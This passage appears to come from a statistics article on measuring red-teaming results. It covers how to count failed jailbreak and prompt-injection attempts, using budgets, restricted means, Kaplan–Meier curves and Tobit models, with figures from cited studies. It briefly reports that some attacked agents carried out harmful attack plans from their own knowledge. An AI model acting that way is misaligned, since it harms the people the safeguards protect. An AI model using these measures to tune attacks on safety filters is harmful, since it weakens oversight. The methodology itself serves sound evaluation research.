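ASR × (average over successes) + (1 − ASR) × K = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55

### Success at every budget

The most complete remedy is to plot the share of all queries answered against the number of attempts allowed. In the example, both curves jump to 50% at 10 attempts. A's curve stays there, while B's rises to 100% at 60 attempts. B's curve is never below A's, so B is at least as good for any limit on attempts.

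One set of runs is enough to draw the whole curve of success rate against attempt budget, because a run that succeeded on attempt 10 would also have succeeded with a budget of 20. This fails if the method plans its attempts differently when its budget is larger. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) gets its success rates for one and three attempts this way, from runs limited to five attempts.

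Nguyen and colleagues recommend such curves because a model that rarely complies on a single attempt may still comply often under repeated attempts. They also warn that attacks using the same number of responses can require different amounts of computation, since some run extra models or heavy calculations between attempts. Plotting the curve against tokens or computing time would show this difference.

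The restricted mean reduces the curve to one number. If T is the number of attempts a query needs, the restricted mean is the average of T with every value above K replaced by K:

E[min(T, K)] = P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + … + P(T > K − 1)

Each term on the right is the share of queries still unanswered after that many attempts, so the sum is the area above the success curve. For A, the share is 1 for the first 10 terms and 0.5 for the other 90, which gives 10 + 45 = 55. For B, it is 1 for the first 10 terms, 0.5 for the next 50 and 0 after that, which gives 10 + 25 = 35.

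A restricted mean is meaningful only if its limit is stated. If K is 60 or less, A and B have the same restricted mean, because they differ only after attempt 60. With a limit of 1,000, A's restricted mean would be 505 and B's would still be 35. When two curves cross, the choice of limit can also determine which method ranks higher.

In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) use a measure closely related to the restricted mean. They attack agents over several turns of conversation, trying up to ten strategies (plans of attack) on each of 176 harmful prompts. Their measure, Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery, adds up the heights of the success curve from the first strategy to the last. A success on the first of ten strategies therefore contributes 10, a success on the tenth contributes 1 and a failure contributes 0. Higher values mean that jailbreaks come sooner or more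 often. In the example, the measure is 45.5 for A and 66 for B.

### Medians and penalties

The median is the number of attempts at which the success curve reaches 50%. Its advantage is that the failed runs' exact values don't matter as long as more than half the runs succeed, but it ignores everything after the halfway point. A and B both reach 50% at 10 attempts, so by this definition they have the same median. If A succeeded on one query fewer, its curve would never reach 50%, and we would know only that its median exceeds 100.

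A penalised average counts each failure as some fixed number of attempts, often more than the budget, to reflect how bad a failure is. The choice of penalty can determine the ranking. Suppose a third method, C, succeeds on 70% of the queries, taking 60 attempts on each, and fails on the rest.

| Attempts counted for each failure | A's average | C's average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 72 |
| 200 | 105 | 102 |
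| 1,000 | 505 | 342 |

A is ahead of C if a failure counts as fewer than 185 attempts, and behind if it counts as more. Nothing in the data favours a penalty of 150 over one of 250. A penalty equal to the budget is easier to defend because it gives the restricted mean, the average number of attempts the method actually used, although it treats a failure as no worse than a success on the last attempt.

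The penalty can't reverse the order of A and B, because B's average is 35 whatever the penalty, and A's is at least 55 for any penalty of 100 or more. The order is also fixed whenever one method's success curve is never below the other's, so the curves show whether the choice of penalty matters.

### When budgets differ between runs

Budgets often vary within a study, for example because money runs out. Suppose researchers give method B 100 attempts on half of the queries, chosen at random, and 50 attempts on the others. B still succeeds on all 50 easy queries on attempt 10. Of the 50 hard queries, 25 have the larger budget and succeed on attempt 60, and the other 25 end without success after attempt 50. The raw success rate is 75%, although B would have succeeded on every query with 100 attempts.

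The Kaplan–Meier estimator corrects this by calculating the chance of success at each attempt among the queries that are still running. Let n_j be the number of queries on which the method makes a j-th attempt, and d_j the number that succeed on it. The estimated share of queries answered within s attempts is

1 − (1 − d_1/n_1) × (1 − d_2/n_2) × … × (1 − d_s/n_s)

On attempt 10, 50 of 100 queries succeed. On attempt 60, only 25 queries are still running and all of them succeed, so the estimate rises to 100%. The restricted mean from this curve is 35, which is correct. Averaging the attempts used on all queries would give 32.5, and averaging over successes alone would give 26.7.

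If every query has the same budget, the Kaplan–Meier curve is the same as the ordinary success curve. This was the case for Talokar and colleagues, who used the estimator but gave every prompt a limit of ten strategies.

The method assumes that the queries abandoned early would have done about as well as those the researchers kept trying. Suppose instead that 25 of the 50 hard queries can never succeed, and the researchers notice this from the responses and abandon them after 50 attempts each. The other 25 succeed on attempt 60. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is again 100%, but the true share is 75%.

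Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, avoid this by fixing each prompt's budget before they see any responses to it. They study how many responses a model generates before the first unsafe one, and try to predict a number that this count will reach or exceed for, say, 90% of prompts. The budget may depend on the prompt, and some prompts are more likely than others to get one large enough to be informative, so the calculation weights prompts to compensate. A prompt with a one-in-four chance of a large enough budget counts four times if it gets one.

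In their experiments, assigning budgets at random, regardless of the prompt, gave unreliable predictions when the total budget was small, because few prompts got enough attempts. Choosing budgets to suit the prompts kept coverage close to 90%. *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (Candès, Lei and Ren, 2021), an earlier paper on the general statistical problem, shows that the strongest guarantees apply when the limits are unrelated to anything about the cases. If the limits depend on known characteristics, the guarantee is only approximate and requires a good estimate of either the limits or the outcomes.

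Talokar and colleagues also compare attack languages by their hazard, the chance that a strategy succeeds on a prompt after all earlier strategies have failed on it. Prompts on which all ten strategies fail stay in the calculation throughout. With Qwen3-Next as the agent, the hazard in Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74 times the hazard in English (95% confidence interval). With Gemini 3 Flash, the hazard in Urdu was 1.18 to 2.08 times the hazard in English.

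Comparing hazards can bring back the selection effect. An attack that quickly succeeds on the easy prompts has only hard ones left, so its later hazard may be lower than that of a weaker attack that still has easy prompts left. Talokar and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing languages within the same harmful task.

### How published studies count failures

Research on image classifiers had this problem before research on language models did. An attack changes an image slightly to make the classifier mislabel it, and each image submitted to the classifier is called a "query", which corresponds to an attempt here. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of an attack called SWITCH on sets of 1,000 images, with a limit of 10,000 attempts per image. The main tables average the number of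 attempts over successful attacks only. The supplement repeats the averages with every failure counted as 10,000 attempts.

The two rows below compare SWITCH with a simplified version of itself on one of the classifiers.

| | Success rate | Average, successes only | Average, all images | Median, successes only | Median, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified version | 39.8% | 152 | 6,077 | 21 | 10,000 |
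| SWITCH | 90.0% | 490 | 1,442 | 67 | 83 |

When only successful attacks are counted, the simplified version seems to need less than a third as many queries as SWITCH, but over all images it uses more than four times as many. Its median of 10,000 is just the query limit, because fewer than half of its attacks succeeded. Including failures hardly changes SWITCH's median but nearly triples its average.

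Including failures can also make SWITCH look worse. In another test on the same classifier, SWITCH averaged 522 attempts over successes and an older attack 942. Over all images, SWITCH averaged 2,685 and the older attack 1,051. A single average also doesn't show how the results depend on the budget. Ma and colleagues plotted success against budget and point out that SWITCH does best when the budget is very small but may level off at a lower success rate when the budget is large.

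Recent studies of language models still differ in how they count failures. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* counts a failed run as the full budget, so its "average total attempts" is a restricted mean. But with a budget of 5, a request that would take 6 attempts and one that would take 6,000 both count as 5.

*LLMail-Inject* (2025), which reports on a prompt-injection competition, averages the number of submissions before a team's first success, but only over teams that eventually succeeded. The average was 89 against a text classifier and 506 against a language model acting as a judge, and the paper concludes that the judge requires about six times as many submissions. If the judge also made more teams give up, these averages understate its advantage.

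Including the failed teams would be harder than in a study with a fixed budget. If a team quit after three submissions, we know only that it needed more than three, and teams probably tended to quit when they were making no progress. A Kaplan–Meier curve could therefore make both defences look easier to beat than they were. Reporting how many teams failed, and how many submissions each had made, would at least show how much the average leaves out.

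### Queries that would never succeed

A censored run stays in the data with a partial record, such as "more than 100 attempts". Averaging over only the successes deletes that run. The data are then truncated, and readers can't tell that the query was ever in the test.

Censoring differs from truncation by death, another term in medical statistics. Deng, Chang and Zhou (2021) explain in *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* that a censored outcome exists but nobody recorded it, whereas a patient's death leaves later outcomes undefined. The accuracy of an answer is likewise undefined when the model refuses to give one.

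A third possibility is that the method would never succeed on a query, however many attempts it made. The number of attempts it needs is then infinite, which makes the ordinary average over the whole list infinite too. The restricted mean is still finite, and the success curve levels off below 100%.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, allows for such queries when it predicts success rates beyond its limit of 100 attempts. The method it adapts assumes that every query has some chance of success per attempt, with the chances following a smooth distribution between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, the predicted success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase. But many queries never succeeded in 100 attempts, so the study adds a separate group whose chance is exactly 0. The predicted success rate then levels off at the share of queries outside that group.

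Researchers can't tell from the data which failed queries belong in the group. A query with a 1-in-10,000 chance of success per attempt has a 99% chance of failing all 100 independent attempts, so it usually looks the same as a query that can never succeed. The difference matters to an attacker who can make a million attempts, but it doesn't affect a comparison within the researchers' 100 attempts.

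### Are harm scores censored?

A failed attack usually scores 0, the lowest value on the scale, so a researcher might treat its harm score as censored too. The standard tool for this is the Tobit model, which the economist James Tobin introduced in 1958 to study household spending on durable goods. It assumes that every response has a hidden severity, Y*, which can be negative, and that the judge records any negative value as 0:

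Y* = a + b·M + e

Y = Y* if Y* is above 0, and Y = 0 otherwise

M is 1 for method B and 0 for method A, and e is normally distributed random variation with mean 0 and the same spread for both methods. The model estimates b, the difference in hidden severity between the methods. It uses the size of each positive score, but for each score of 0 it uses only the probability that Y* falls below the floor.

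This makes sense for an instrument with a detection limit. A water sample with too little lead to measure still contains some lead, and the model accounts for such amounts when it estimates averages. A refusal has no comparable hidden amount of harm, so 0 is usually the right score.

A Tobit model relies heavily on hidden values that aren't in the data. In the earlier 100-query example, method A succeeded on 60 queries, with an average harm score of 0.80, and scored 0 on the other 40. A Tobit model that matches the 60% success rate and the 0.80 average gives those 40 responses an average hidden severity of −0.64. It also predicts that about 19% of all responses score above 1, which the scale doesn't allow.

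The model also uses the same hidden average to determine both how often a method succeeds and how severe its successes are, so a method with a higher hidden average must have more successes and a higher average score among them. In the example, B succeeded on all 100 queries but averaged only 0.71 on them, so no Tobit model of this form can fit both methods.

The hidden severity could instead mean the harm a response would have done if the model had answered. That quantity is meaningful, and a model without safety training could help measure it. But it would never be negative, and it might be highest for the requests that models refuse most firmly, such as requests for malware, whereas the Tobit model gives those requests the lowest values.

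Some harm scores may be censored in other ways. A judge that rounds slightly useful answers down to 0 creates a real floor, and the top of the scale can also hide differences. In Nguyen and colleagues' Llama 2 results, for example, PAIR and persuasive rewording both had an implied conditional mean of 1, the maximum, so the scale can't show whether one attack's answers were more harmful than the other's.

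Stopping at the first success can censor harm scores too. Talokar and colleagues record the highest harm score that any strategy achieves on a prompt, but they stop once a strategy succeeds. If the first strategy succeeds, the prompt gets one chance at a high score instead of the ten it would get if the earlier strategies had failed. That early success may also score low, because some agents completed the attacker's plan from their own knowledge without using the tools that the harm score checks for. The recorded score is then a lower limit on the highest score that all ten strategies would have produced. Running all ten on every prompt would remove this censoring but require more attempts.
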